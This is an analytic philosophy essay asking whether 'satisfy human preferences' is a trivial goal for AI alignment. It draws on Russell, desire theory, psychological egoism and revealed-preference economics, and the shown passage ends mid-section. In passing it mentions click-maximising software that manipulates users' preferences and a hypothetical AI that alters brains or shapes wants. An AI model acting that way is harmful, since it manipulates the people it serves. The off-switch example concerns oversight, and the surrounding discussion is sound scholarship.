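# Is "Give People What They Want" an Empty Goal for AI? Preference Satisfaction, Higher-Order Preferences and the Charge of Triviality

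## The preference-based target and the charge that it is empty

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. "Values" is a vague term for engineers to work with, so one popular way to make the goal more precise is to say that a well-designed AI should bring about what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes this as the common approach in much of the AI safety literature, where researchers infer preferences from behaviour or feedback and then build a system that optimises for them.

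Some critics think that this goal gives wrong answers, while others complain that it gives none. When asked what will happen to human freedom once such an AI runs the world, defenders often reply that if you care about freedom, then freedom is one of your preferences and the AI will protect it. The same reply works for almost anything else you might name, so it seems suspiciously easy. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on exactly what the critics are alleging, which takes a few definitions to state.

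### What the target is

A preference is an attitude that ranks one state of affairs above another. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee this morning has a preference. So does someone who would rather a forest survive after her death than burn down, even if none of her choices will ever affect it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in a person's choices.

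A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. Suppose Ana prefers Thai food to pizza, and pizza to no dinner. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 record that order, but so do 3, 2 and 1. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. If Ana thinks a certain pizza is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Thai food and a 40 per cent chance of no dinner, then 10, 6 and 0 fit her preferences (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6) and 3, 2 and 1 do not (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, not 2). In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms ranks gambles by this kind of weighted average, called expected utility. The axioms require, among other things, that she can compare any two options and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

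The theorem concerns only the form of preferences, so a torturer can obey the axioms as well as a nurse can. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that expected utility theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

The principal is the person or group whose preferences the AI is supposed to satisfy. Economists use the word for an employer, whose employee is the agent acting on her behalf. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell draws this comparison but notes that an employee has interests of his own, while Russell's proposed machine has none.

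People also have preferences about their preferences, called higher-order preferences. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette but wishes she did not want it has one that conflicts with her craving.

The preference-satisfaction target, then, is the proposal that an AI should bring about what one or more people prefer. It usually comes in company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a "preferentist" approach to alignment, made up of four theses:

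- **How people decide.** Human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- **What rationality is.** Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- **Alignment with one person.** An AI aligned with a single principal acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
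- **Alignment with many people.** An AI aligned with several principals acts to satisfy their combined preferences as far as it can.

They call this a cluster of views rather than a unified theory, but they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four theses. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the outputs that people favour. Someone can hold some of the theses without the others. For example, they could accept the last two, which are the only ones that set a goal for an AI, while thinking that human beings are very bad at maximising anything. The charge of emptiness applies mostly to the goal for a single principal, because "it will do what you want" sounds hardest to dispute there.

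Russell gave the target its best-known statement in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which sets out three principles for people who build AI. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" very broadly, writing that they are "all-encompassing; they cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future."

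Russell chose the word "preferences" deliberately. In a passage from the book that Nathan Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that "values" suggests a moral code, which critics then suspect him of wanting to install. He says he means the technical notion of utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He also does not propose one set of preferences for everybody. A machine would learn a separate model for each person to predict which life they would prefer, and could in principle keep billions of these models.

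### The absorption argument

If preferences cover everything a person might care about, a defender of the target can answer nearly every worry about it by saying that people's preferences already account for that worry. Russell responds this way in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* to the fear that people who depend on capable machines will grow feeble. He says his first principle already includes this, since human beings do not want to be enfeebled in the long run.

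The reply extends to an AI far more capable than any human. People worry about what would follow even if its builders really made it satisfy your preferences.

They worry, for instance, that life will lose its meaning when nothing a human does makes any difference. The answer is that the AI would predict which lives you would find pointless and avoid them. It might alter your brain so that you found an idle life meaningful. If you objected to that, it would look for something else. At the extreme, it could leave you in a world with real challenges, prevent anyone from building another such machine, and then destroy itself so that your efforts mattered again.

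Another worry is that an AI of this kind concentrates power in whoever directs it. But a person can coherently want other people to get what they want. If you direct the AI and deeply value other people's freedom, their freedom is among your preferences, and the AI would secure it.

A third worry is that an AI might be given a crude goal. An AI told to make everyone happy might stimulate the pleasure centres of every brain around the clock, which writers on AI call wireheading. Someone who recoils from that world does not prefer it, however much pleasure it contains, so an AI that aimed to satisfy her preferences would not bring it about.

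The same reply applies to the remaining two worries. Anyone who thinks human values should keep changing already has a preference for that, and anyone who would hate a future that is cruel to animals has a preference about animals.

In each case the listener faces a dilemma. Either you mind the result, and then the AI avoids it, or you do not mind, and then you have no complaint. Should it turn out that you would hate every possible result, the AI has already searched for a better one more thoroughly than you could, so further thought on your part is no help. The absorption argument, as this line of reply may be called, comes to this:

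1. Every concern that a person has about the outcome is one of that person's preferences.
2. An AI that fully satisfies a person's preferences meets every preference that the person has.
3. So an AI that fully satisfies a person's preferences leaves none of that person's concerns about the outcome unmet.

The argument is valid as long as "preference" keeps one meaning throughout (the verb "want", which usually replaces it, has more than one). It also reveals a real mistake. If someone imagines that an AI has fully satisfied Ana's preferences, and then describes a result that Ana detests all things considered, he has either contradicted himself or switched to somebody else's preferences without saying so.

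But the argument depends on the word "fully", and preferences can conflict. A doctor may want her patients to need her and also want nobody to be ill, and no AI, however capable, can give her both. If we replace "fully" with "as far as possible, given how much she cares about each", premise 2 describes something a machine might achieve, but the conclusion becomes weaker. The AI could not have met any of her remaining concerns without sacrificing something she cares about more, but she could still feel a good deal of regret.

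Premise 1 faces a different difficulty. Some people object less to the world an AI might build than to the fact that an AI would have built it. To cover them, the defender has to count the whole history of the world, including who decided what, as part of the "outcome". The defender can do so, but each time he widens the term, premise 1 becomes harder to deny and the critic has more reason to ask whether it excludes anything.

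Intelligent people go on debating meaning, democracy and animals even after supposing alignment solved, which would be odd if the absorption argument settled everything. A defender of the argument can explain this in several ways. Perhaps the debaters are doing politics. Someone who cares about animals knows that the AI will probably not answer to her alone, so she is looking for allies. Or they may have in mind weaker systems, spread across many owners, none able to remake the world alone. Or they may expect that engineers will be able to point an AI at rough goals, such as a guaranteed income for all or the protection of elections, long before they can point it at anything as intricate as one person's preferences. All of these explanations are plausible, but a defender who offers any of them concedes a lot, because each means that the debate concerns a question the absorption argument leaves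 open.

### Emptiness, untestability and circularity

People who call the target trivial may mean that it rules nothing out, that no evidence could show an AI had missed it, or that its definition refers back to itself. A goal can have one of these faults without the others.

A goal is empty if it rules nothing out. The preference-based target is nearly empty until someone names a principal, the person whose preferences count, because for almost any world, however grim, one can imagine a person who would rank it first. Once the principal is Ana, and Ana has preferences, the target rules out every result that she ranks below the best one the AI can achieve. An instruction to deliver a parcel to the address on its label works similarly. It doesn't mention a street, but a courier with a labelled parcel can still take it to many wrong places.

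Russell grants that his first principle sounds like "motherhood and apple pie", since of course machines should be good for human beings. He answers in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that the usual way of building AI contains no such requirement. In what he calls the standard model, designers write down an objective and the machine optimises it, whether or not the objective is good for anyone. For example, he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks will learn to make users' clicks more predictable, rather than simply adjusting to their tastes. A company that adopted the preference target would have to count that as a failure.

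The target also affects how a machine should be designed, at least when combined with Russell's second principle, that the machine is uncertain about what people prefer. Suppose a household robot is considering a plan that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose instead that the robot announces the plan and leaves the off switch within the owner's reach. If she knows which case holds and acts on it, she stops the bad plan and permits the good one, and the average rises to 6 (0.6 × 10). Russell cites the general result, published by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, that a robot uncertain about a human's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let the human switch it off. The calculation above makes the large assumption that the owner knows her own preferences.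 Even so, an empty goal would give no grounds for choosing between a robot that guards its off switch and one that leaves it alone.

A goal is neither true nor false, so the charge of untestability applies less easily to the target than to the claim that a particular AI has achieved it. That claim can be untestable even when the goal has plenty of content. "Keep the number of grains of sand on this beach even" rules out half of all the possibilities, but nobody could check whether it had been achieved. With preferences, the claim becomes untestable when a defender counts every result as success. If Ana welcomes the new world, he says that the AI has satisfied her preferences, and if she weeps, he says that it has satisfied deeper preferences that she does not know she has. This fault lies in how he defends the claim, and a defender can avoid it by agreeing beforehand that Ana's considered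 protest would count as failure.

The target is circular because "I want my preferences satisfied" is itself a preference. If it were Ana's only preference, the AI would have nothing to act on, like an executor told to give everything to "the heir named in this will" when the will names nobody. But Ana also prefers Thai food to pizza, which gives the AI something to act on. A definition that refers to itself may have no solution, one, or many, and finding out which takes further work.

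### What the tautology leaves open

Much of the absorption argument's persuasive force comes from the tautology "an AI that does what you want does what you want." This holds for any machine, from a thermostat to a superintelligence, whether or not anyone ever builds it, and it would hold even if no human wanted anything. It therefore gives no guidance on what to build. A plan for an actual AI needs at least four more claims, each of which could be false.

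One assumption is that you have a determinate preference. Someone torn between a career in law and a career in music may rank neither above the other. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would tip the balance, but often it does not. Her preferences then have a gap, and no single utility function represents them, because the 1944 theorem assumes that she can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that we should expect such gaps, since people construct preferences out of reasons and values that may have no common measure. Some would add that people have not yet formed preferences about the distant future. The target survives in a weaker form, in which the AI avoids whatever the person definitely ranks lower but has no instruction about options she cannot rank. In a choice between two very different futures for humanity, those unranked comparisons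 might cover most of what matters.

A determinate preference is of little use to an AI that cannot discover it. In the passage Gardels quotes, Russell says that a machine's predictions of people's preferences will be highly uncertain and incomplete, and that the machine should take this into account. More data alone would not solve the problem. *Constructive Alignment* points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that has shaped what they want can score as well as one that respects their agency.

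The fact that someone has a preference does not show that it deserves to be satisfied. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. A defender of the preference-based target can reply that those users would also prefer not to be people who fall for flattery. This is true of some users, but the reply fails for anyone who is content with flattery and has no higher-order preference against it. Better information may not help either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel considers an AI that follows only the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well about means to their ends. He finds that this removes many errors but does little about self-harming or unethical preferences, so designers may still need to limit what the AI can do.

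Russell seems to accept a limit of this sort. He tells Gardels that if a religious belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps that belief "every time". A plain sum of satisfactions would not guarantee this, because with enough believers, each gaining a little, the total could favour killing you. His answer depends on some judgement about which preferences count, and the instruction to satisfy preferences does not contain it.

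Finally, the absorption argument depends on who the principal is. It is addressed to each reader as "you" and holds that the AI will take care of whatever she minds about, but no AI can do this for two farmers who each want all the water in the same river. Russell suggests in his exchange with Gardels that a simple utilitarian AI would add up everyone's utilities and accept the trade-offs. A defender of the absorption argument may reply that the problem is political, and that people who dislike whoever is about to control the AI should try to stop him, as they would oppose any candidate who threatened their livelihood. That may be good advice, but it doesn't make the argument an answer to people who fear concentrated power, because an AI that does exactly what a dictator wants satisfies both premises with the dictator as principal and leaves everyone else's concerns unaddressed.

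## Two senses of wanting

Even with a single principal whom nobody fears, the absorption argument depends on its first premise, that every concern a person has about the outcome is one of her preferences. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a preference. Ordinary English does not help much, because people use "want" in at least two ways.

In 1969, the philosopher Justin Gosling described a man who has worked in his room all morning and badly wants to go for a walk. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company. The man visits him with a sinking heart, and says afterwards that he did not want to go at all. But nobody forced him, so you could also say that he must have wanted the visit more than the walk. Both remarks sound true, but they contradict each other unless "want" means something different in each.

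Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, uses Gosling's case to separate two senses of desire. In the behavioural sense, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways you believe would bring it about, so you want to do everything you do voluntarily. The strength of such a desire depends on what you would choose. What you want most is what you would pick from all the options, and what you want next is what you would pick if that one were missing. In the attraction sense, wanting something means finding it appealing and viewing it with some enthusiasm or pleasure, and the desire is stronger the more the thing appeals to you. People often do things they do not want to do in this second sense.

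Other philosophers have made much the same distinction. Heathwood quotes G. F. Schueler's *Desire* (1995), which contrasts a philosophers' sense of "desire", covering whatever moves someone to act, with an ordinary sense in which a person can consider her desires and decide not to act even on a strong one. The term "pro attitude", which philosophers use for appetites, principles and loyalties, is ambiguous in the same way, since being "for" something can mean that it moves you to act or that you like it.

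Not everyone accepts that there are two senses. Michael Smith thinks desire is really a disposition to act, while Galen Strawson thinks feeling is more fundamental to it. One could also say, following a remark by David Hume, that there is one kind of desire with two magnitudes: how strongly it influences the will and how violently it is felt. Heathwood doubts that describing desire this way makes much difference, since either magnitude can be zero. Someone would still have to decide which magnitude an AI should go by.

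### Pizza and radios

In the behavioural sense, the premise is true more or less by definition. Suppose a man says he is concerned about the treatment of animals. He has a behavioural preference about animals if this concern would ever change his choice between two futures. If it never would, however freely he could choose, a defender of the argument can say it was never much of a concern.

In the attraction sense, the premise is sometimes false. Gosling's man is concerned about his acquaintance, yet the visit doesn't appeal to him. Some people in his position may feel some attraction to doing their duty, but a defender of the premise would need evidence that this attraction is present in every grudging act of duty, and the absorption argument was supposed to work without evidence.

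The choice of sense also affects what an AI would do. In a case that Heathwood calls Pig Slice, you and a good friend both secretly crave the last slice of a pizza. You say you're full and let your friend have it. The craving lasts all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. You got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense but not in the attraction sense.

Heathwood's own subject is the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If "wants" is meant in the behavioural sense, then giving up the slice was in your own best interest, which wrongly implies that you sacrificed nothing. He concludes that only attraction desires bear on well-being. He admits that real cases are more complicated, since you may enjoy your friend's enjoyment or feel too guilty to enjoy the slice yourself, and he counts those feelings towards your well-being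 too.

In the simple version of the case, an AI that went by attraction would make sure you got the slice, overruling your decision to be generous. An AI that went by behavioural preference would let your friend eat it. Most people would probably think the second AI treated them with more respect, so a defender has good reason to adopt the behavioural sense. But if Heathwood is right, the defender then can't promise that the AI will make your life go better, even though "It will give you what you want" sounds like a promise of both respect and a better life.

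The behavioural sense also counts too many things as wants. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. He could not see how this gave him even a weak reason to turn on radios, and Heathwood adds that doing so would not benefit him either. Yet if wanting is only a disposition to pursue something, someone in this state has an unmet want whenever he sees a radio that is off, and an AI that satisfied wants would turn it on.

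A defender can reply that a preference, in this debate, ranks whole states of affairs. Radio Man may turn on every radio he passes and still not care whether the future is full of playing radios or quiet. This is a good reply, but it means the defender no longer counts every disposition to pursue something as a preference, and has to explain which dispositions express a ranking and which are only tics.

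The same move helps with a case Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman. Lois, visiting a museum, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, but feels no emotion because she knows that dinosaurs are extinct. By the test of hypothetical choice, her desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur is one of the strongest she has all day, and it is satisfied. An AI that added up satisfied desires could greatly increase its total by mentioning horrors that are very unlikely to happen. An AI that followed Lois's ranking of futures would have no reason to do this, because she does not rank a day on which she hears such a remark above an otherwise identical day on which she doesn't.

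### The parallel with psychological egoism

A similar argument appears in the older debate over psychological egoism, the theory that everyone ultimately pursues only their own interest. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, examines a popular argument for the theory. Since I always act on my own motives, the argument goes, I am always after something for myself. The premise is a tautology, since nobody acts on someone else's motives, and Feinberg replies that it implies nothing about what those motives aim at. The egoist still has to show that every voluntary action springs from a selfish motive.

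In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler had already granted that every affection is a man's own. If that makes every affection self-love, he wrote, then all action comes from self-love. But then we would have no words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his advantage and one who rushes to certain ruin for revenge or for a friend.

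Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, traces the mistake to confusing the subject of a desire (the person who has it) with its object (the thing it is for). The word "satisfaction" encourages this confusion because a desire is satisfied when its object comes about, while a person is satisfied when she feels pleased. Either can happen without the other. If a woman wants a forest to outlive her and it does, her desire is satisfied although she is no longer alive to feel pleased.

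The defender of the absorption argument makes its premise safe by stretching "preference" to cover anything that could move a person, as the egoist does with "selfish". Hauptli (2013) explains in a set of teaching notes, *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*, that if "selfish" comes to mean "motivated", the egoist's theory amounts to the claim that all motivated acts are motivated. Anyone who uses the word this way must then distinguish selfish acts done for others from selfish acts done for oneself. Likewise, someone who calls every concern a preference needs a new way to distinguish convictions from appetites, and the pizza case suggests that an AI would need one too.

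The breadth of "preference" makes the premise uninformative but not false, because a word that covers everything can still apply correctly. Hauptli cites J. L. Mackie's remark that if everything were red, we would have no word for red, but everything would still be red.

Ana's concern for the forest is a preference, but it doesn't follow that she cares about getting her preferences satisfied. That inference repeats the egoist's error. Moran thinks that egoists look at a person from outside, see someone whose desires may or may not be met, and then assume that she sees herself the same way. An engineer may find it useful to describe Ana as a stock of preferences, but she is thinking about trees, and would not accept a substitute that left her equally content.

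But the absorption argument does not have to make that slide, so the parallel with egoism ends here. The egoist needs a false conclusion about what people aim at, whereas a defender of the AI target can agree with Butler that people care about friends, enemies and forests for their own sake, and even relies on it. Feinberg retells a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which Abraham Lincoln stopped a coach to lift some piglets out of the mud and then said that he had acted selfishly, for his own peace of mind. Feinberg answers that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he had already cared about the pigs. The defender can agree, and say that the machine should rescue the pigs, because that is what Lincoln wanted, rather than sedate him to give him peace of mind.

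Sober (1992) objects that Butler's version of Feinberg's answer concerns what people want, while hedonism, the theory that pleasure is our only ultimate aim, concerns why they want it. Lincoln might have cared about the pigs only because caring about them led to pleasure. Tilley (2018) rejects two replies to Sober but thinks Butler's argument still blocks a persuasive inference to the conclusion that we intrinsically desire only pleasure. The disagreement would have practical consequences for an AI, because a man who wanted the pigs saved only for his own calm would lose little if the AI sedated him. The AI could tell whether a particular man had that motive only from evidence about him.

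Feinberg's rule that tautologies entail no facts does not refute the absorption argument either. The argument's conclusion is only about what would be true if an AI fully satisfied someone's preferences, so it states no fact about any machine. If "wanting" has its behavioural sense throughout, the argument contains no fallacy, but it is not very informative.

### Preferences that follow from reasons

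Calling a concern a preference may also get the explanation backwards. Suppose a man shops for food today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He wants to avoid that hunger, but Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that we may ascribe this desire to him simply because the thought of being hungry moved him to act. The desire need not have been a separate cause. Nagel called desires reached through deliberation "motivated" and denied that a further, unmotivated desire must always lie behind them.

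If he was right, telling Ana that she "has a preference" for keeping a promise to a dead friend may add nothing to her own claim that the promise gives her a reason to keep it. She has the preference because she accepts the reason, and she would lose the preference if she came to think the reason was a bad one.

Many philosophers think Nagel was wrong. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, argues that the passage defeats at most one rather silly argument for the Humean view that beliefs move people only with the help of desires. It does not show, he argues, that a belief can motivate anyone without a causally active desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version of the Humean view, in which action always requires a desire and reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores a position in between, in which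 all motivation involves desire but desires are open to rational assessment.

A defender of the preference target does not have to settle this, because on any of these views Ana ranks futures in which she keeps the promise above futures in which she breaks it, and an AI can act on that ranking. But if her preference is based on a reason, someone can still ask whether the reason is good, and pointing out that she has the preference does not answer that question.

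### "This would be wrong even if I came to want it"

Some convictions seem hard to treat as preferences. Suppose Ana thinks it is wrong to set animals fighting for sport, and that it would still be wrong if she came to enjoy it. Her concern seems to be about something other than her preferences.

Still, Ana's current preferences can rank futures in which she wants other things. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, notes that a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction. The made-up numbers below illustrate this for Ana. The middle column gives the utility she assigns to each future today, and the last column shows how well that future would satisfy the preferences she would have in it.

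| Future | Ana's utility today | Satisfaction by her preferences in that future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fights, and Ana objects to them | 10 | 10 |
| No fights, and Ana would enjoy them | 7 | 2 |
| Fights, and Ana objects to them | 1 | 1 |
| Fights, and Ana enjoys them | 0 | 10 |

Ana would rather become a frustrated fan in a world without fights (7) than a contented fan in a world with them (0). An AI that ranked futures by the last column would rate the first and fourth equally. If it ranked them by her utility today, it would pick the first, and would never turn her into a fan in order to please her with fights. So the defender can account for the words "even if I came to want it".

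He has more trouble with the word "wrong". If Ben thinks animal fights are harmless fun, he and Ana contradict each other. If Ana merely prefers a world without fights and Ben prefers one with them, both can describe their preferences accurately, and there is nothing for either to be mistaken about. If Ben is the principal, Ana's ranking counts only if he happens to care about it, but she judged that the fights would be wrong whoever was in charge.

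A judgement can also turn out to be mistaken by the standards of the person who made it. Suppose Ana had instead mistakenly thought it wrong to put a dying animal out of its pain, even if she came to want to. Her ranking today would protect that error as firmly as it protects her insight about the fights. If she holds her view as a judgement, she can add "unless I have this wrong", but the numbers in the middle column do not include that qualification.

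The defender's best reply is that an AI acting for Ana needs only to choose between futures, which it can do whether or not her judgement is true. Her ranking of any two futures that anyone can describe, including futures in which Ben is in charge, reflects her conviction. If she allows that she may be mistaken, she can also prefer futures in which she finds out. Expressivists about ethics would go further, because they hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude and does not primarily describe a fact. On their view, Ana would be expressing how far her attitude extends when she says "even if I came to want it", and the ranking would leave out much less than it seems to.

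Expressivism is controversial, but the first part of the reply does not depend on it. If Ana is the principal, the reply works as an account of what the AI should do for her. But it does not help someone decide whether to act on Ana's ranking or Ben's, a question her original judgement did address.

### "I want whatever is right"

Some people, if asked what a powerful AI should do, would say they want it to do what is right, whatever that is. They might only mean honesty, fairness and the other things they already think right, and an AI could learn that list. Pigden reports that Philippa Foot thought saying someone wanted to do the right thing is just another way of saying that he acted because he thought it right. On this view, the AI would need to look at the person's particular judgements about what is right.

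But Ana may mean it more strictly. She believes in honesty, but if someone convinced her that a certain lie was right, she would want the lie. Her preference then doesn't specify which futures are right. Let u(x) be the utility she gives to a future x, and r(x) be how right it is. She wants u(x) to equal r(x). An AI could read every thought in her head, learn this equation, and still not know r(x) for any x.

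Butler describes a similarly unspecified desire in a note reproduced on Bible Hub, where a man toils for the promise of a great reward without any distinct idea of what it will be. Butler wanted to show that such a man acts from a general desire for his own happiness rather than from any particular passion. But the man can at least suppose that whoever promised the reward knows what it is, while in Ana's case there is no such person.

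The AI cannot fill the blank by defining "right" as whatever satisfies Ana's preferences. That only adds r(x) = u(x), and any numbers would fit both equations as long as u and r matched. Heathwood finds a similar circularity in a theory of well-being that defines what is good for you as what a fully informed version of you would want for you. That informed self might despise you for your ignorance, so some theorists stipulate that her only aim is your good. The theory then defines your good as whatever someone who wants your good would want for you.

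The defender's best reply here is to appeal to uncertainty. A patient may want whichever drug will cure her without knowing which one that is. Her preference is not empty, and her doctor can find out which drug it is. An AI might likewise act on Ana's preference without knowing what is right, by assigning probabilities to rival views about what is right. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance to a view on which some plan is mildly good (+2) and a 30 per cent chance to a view on which the plan is seriously wrong (−10). The plan's expected value is −1.6 (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10), which is worse than doing nothing (0), so the AI does not carry it out.

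This does show that "whatever is right" can guide action. But the doctor knows what a cure would look like and can check whether the patient has recovered. The AI needs percentages, and a scale on which one view's −10 is five times as large as another view's +2, and Ana has supplied neither. If there are facts about rightness that do not depend on anyone's preferences, the AI has to do moral philosophy to find them. If rightness depends on what people would want after reflection, it has to know which kind of reflection counts. If there are no facts about rightness, nothing could satisfy Ana's preference. Russell avoided the word "values" because it suggests a moral code, but an AI with a principal like Ana would have to work one out.

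## Whether choices can refute a claim about preferences

An AI that acts on Ana's ranking of futures has to learn that ranking, and in Russell's design its ultimate evidence is human behaviour. If a claim about her preferences were compatible with anything she did, the AI could never learn from her behaviour that the claim was wrong. Economists had a similar worry in the 1930s. They explained purchases by saying that shoppers maximise utility, but nobody could observe utility, so it was hard to say which purchases would count against the explanation.

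In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested starting from the purchases instead. When a shopper buys one basket of goods and could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference, if she buys basket x when she could have afforded a different basket y, she must never buy y when she could have afforded x.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread. On Monday an apple costs 2 euros and a loaf costs 1, and she buys 4 apples and 1 loaf. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 1 apple and 4 loaves. She spends 9 euros each day, when the other basket would have cost 6. If she always likes a little more food, she can't be indifferent between the baskets, because on either day she could have bought the other one and spent the remaining 3 euros on more food. Her choices therefore reveal that she prefers each basket to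 the other, and no utility function can assign each a higher number than the other.

Some contradictions appear only over a longer series of choices. For example, a shopper spends 5 euros a day for three days on apples, loaves and cheeses. Basket A holds 1 apple and 2 loaves, B holds 1 loaf and 2 cheeses, and C holds 2 apples and 1 cheese.

| Day | Price of an apple, a loaf, a cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
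| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | A |
| Tuesday | 1, 3, 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Wednesday | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | C |

No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom. For instance, she bought A when she could have afforded B, but she could not afford A when she bought B. But taken together, the three purchases rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, covers chains of choices of any length. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) calls one basket directly revealed preferred to another if a shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other, and revealed preferred if a chain of such choices connects the two. She satisfies GARP if she never buys a basket when one revealed preferred to it would have cost less than she spent.

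### What Afriat proved

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of a shopper's purchases can conflict with utility maximisation only by violating GARP. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function gives each basket she bought at least as high a number as any other she could have afforded that day. "Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, rises whenever she gets more of any good, and is concave (roughly, extra goods never become more valuable as she gets more of them).

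The theorem comes with a method for checking. Give each day t an unknown utility u_t for the basket she bought, and an unknown positive number λ_t for the utility of an extra euro that day. The purchases fit a well-behaved utility function exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies, for every pair of days s and t:

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − cost of basket t at day t's prices)

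In other words, the basket from day s can't be better than the basket from day t by more than the extra money it would have taken to buy it on day t was worth. For the shopper with apples and bread, the other basket always cost 3 euros less, so the inequalities are:

- u_Tuesday ≤ u_Monday − 3λ_Monday
- u_Monday ≤ u_Tuesday − 3λ_Tuesday

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ_Monday + λ_Tuesday), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

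If she had instead bought 1 apple and 7 loaves on Monday, and 7 apples and 1 loaf on Tuesday, she would still have spent 9 euros each day, but the other day's basket would have cost 15. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 now satisfies the inequalities. The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) builds the utility function by taking the smallest of several simple functions, one for each purchase. Here, the utility of a apples and b loaves is the smaller of 2a + b − 9 and a + 2b − 9, which equals 0 for both baskets she bought and is at most 0 for anything she could have afforded on either day. Other utility functions would also fit her purchases, so passing the test does not show exactly what she prefers.

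Afriat's result assumes local non-satiation, which means that near any basket there is always another the shopper would strictly prefer. Without this assumption, any purchases would pass the test, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets has a constant utility function, and anything she buys maximises it. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that GARP follows from local non-satiation alone and yet guarantees a utility function with much stronger properties. Purchases therefore can't test those properties separately. If any locally non-satiated utility function fits a finite list of purchases, a continuous, concave one fits it as well.

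### How often people pass, and how often chance would

People make small mistakes, so economists often measure how badly someone violates GARP. A common measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is the fraction to which one would have to shrink a person's budgets before the contradiction disappeared. For the shopper with apples and bread, it is two thirds, because with more than 6 of her 9 euros she could still have afforded the basket she turned down and had money left over. A person who satisfies GARP scores 1, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that someone who violates GARP can also score 1 when a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

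Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested how consistently people choose in a large experiment in the Netherlands. A blog post on the study, *Who is rational?* (2011), gives the sample as 1,182 households. According to the study's online appendix, each subject made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red account. For each decision, a computer randomly drew a budget line, whose slope set how many tokens a subject had to give up in one account to gain one in the other. Every line met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more, and neither axis above 100.

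The consistency scores varied markedly within and across social groups. In their working paper, Choi and colleagues report higher scores for men than for women, for younger people than for older people, and for people with more income and education than for those with less. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after controlling for current income, education and family structure. The figure changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and a standard personality test. Something they did not measure could cause both consistency and wealth, so this does not show that consistency makes people rich. But if everyone passed the test no matter what they chose, all the scores would be the same and could not be related to wealth.

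A test that people can fail may still be too easy to pass. Suppose the shopper with apples and bread picks a point at random on each day's budget line, with every point equally likely. She contradicts herself only if she buys more than 3 apples on Monday and more than 3 loaves on Tuesday. Each day she could buy anything from 0 to 4.5 of the more expensive good, so each of these purchases has a probability of one third, and the probability of both is one ninth. A shopper with no preferences would pass eight times out of nine, so we would learn very little when someone passes. If the two budget lines did not cross, she would always pass.

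This is why economists care about a test's power, the chance that it detects someone who is not maximising anything. The 25 decisions in the experiment form 300 pairs and many longer chains, giving a random chooser far more chances to contradict herself than two shopping trips do. An AI that watches Ana make a few unrelated decisions will probably find them consistent, but this is only weak evidence that it has understood her.

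### Maurice stays home

All of these tests assume that we know when two options are the same. If the shopper says she bought apples on Monday because her sister was coming to dinner, we may decide that "apples for my sister" and "apples for me" are different goods. Then she couldn't have bought Monday's basket on Tuesday at any price, so her choices no longer contradict each other.

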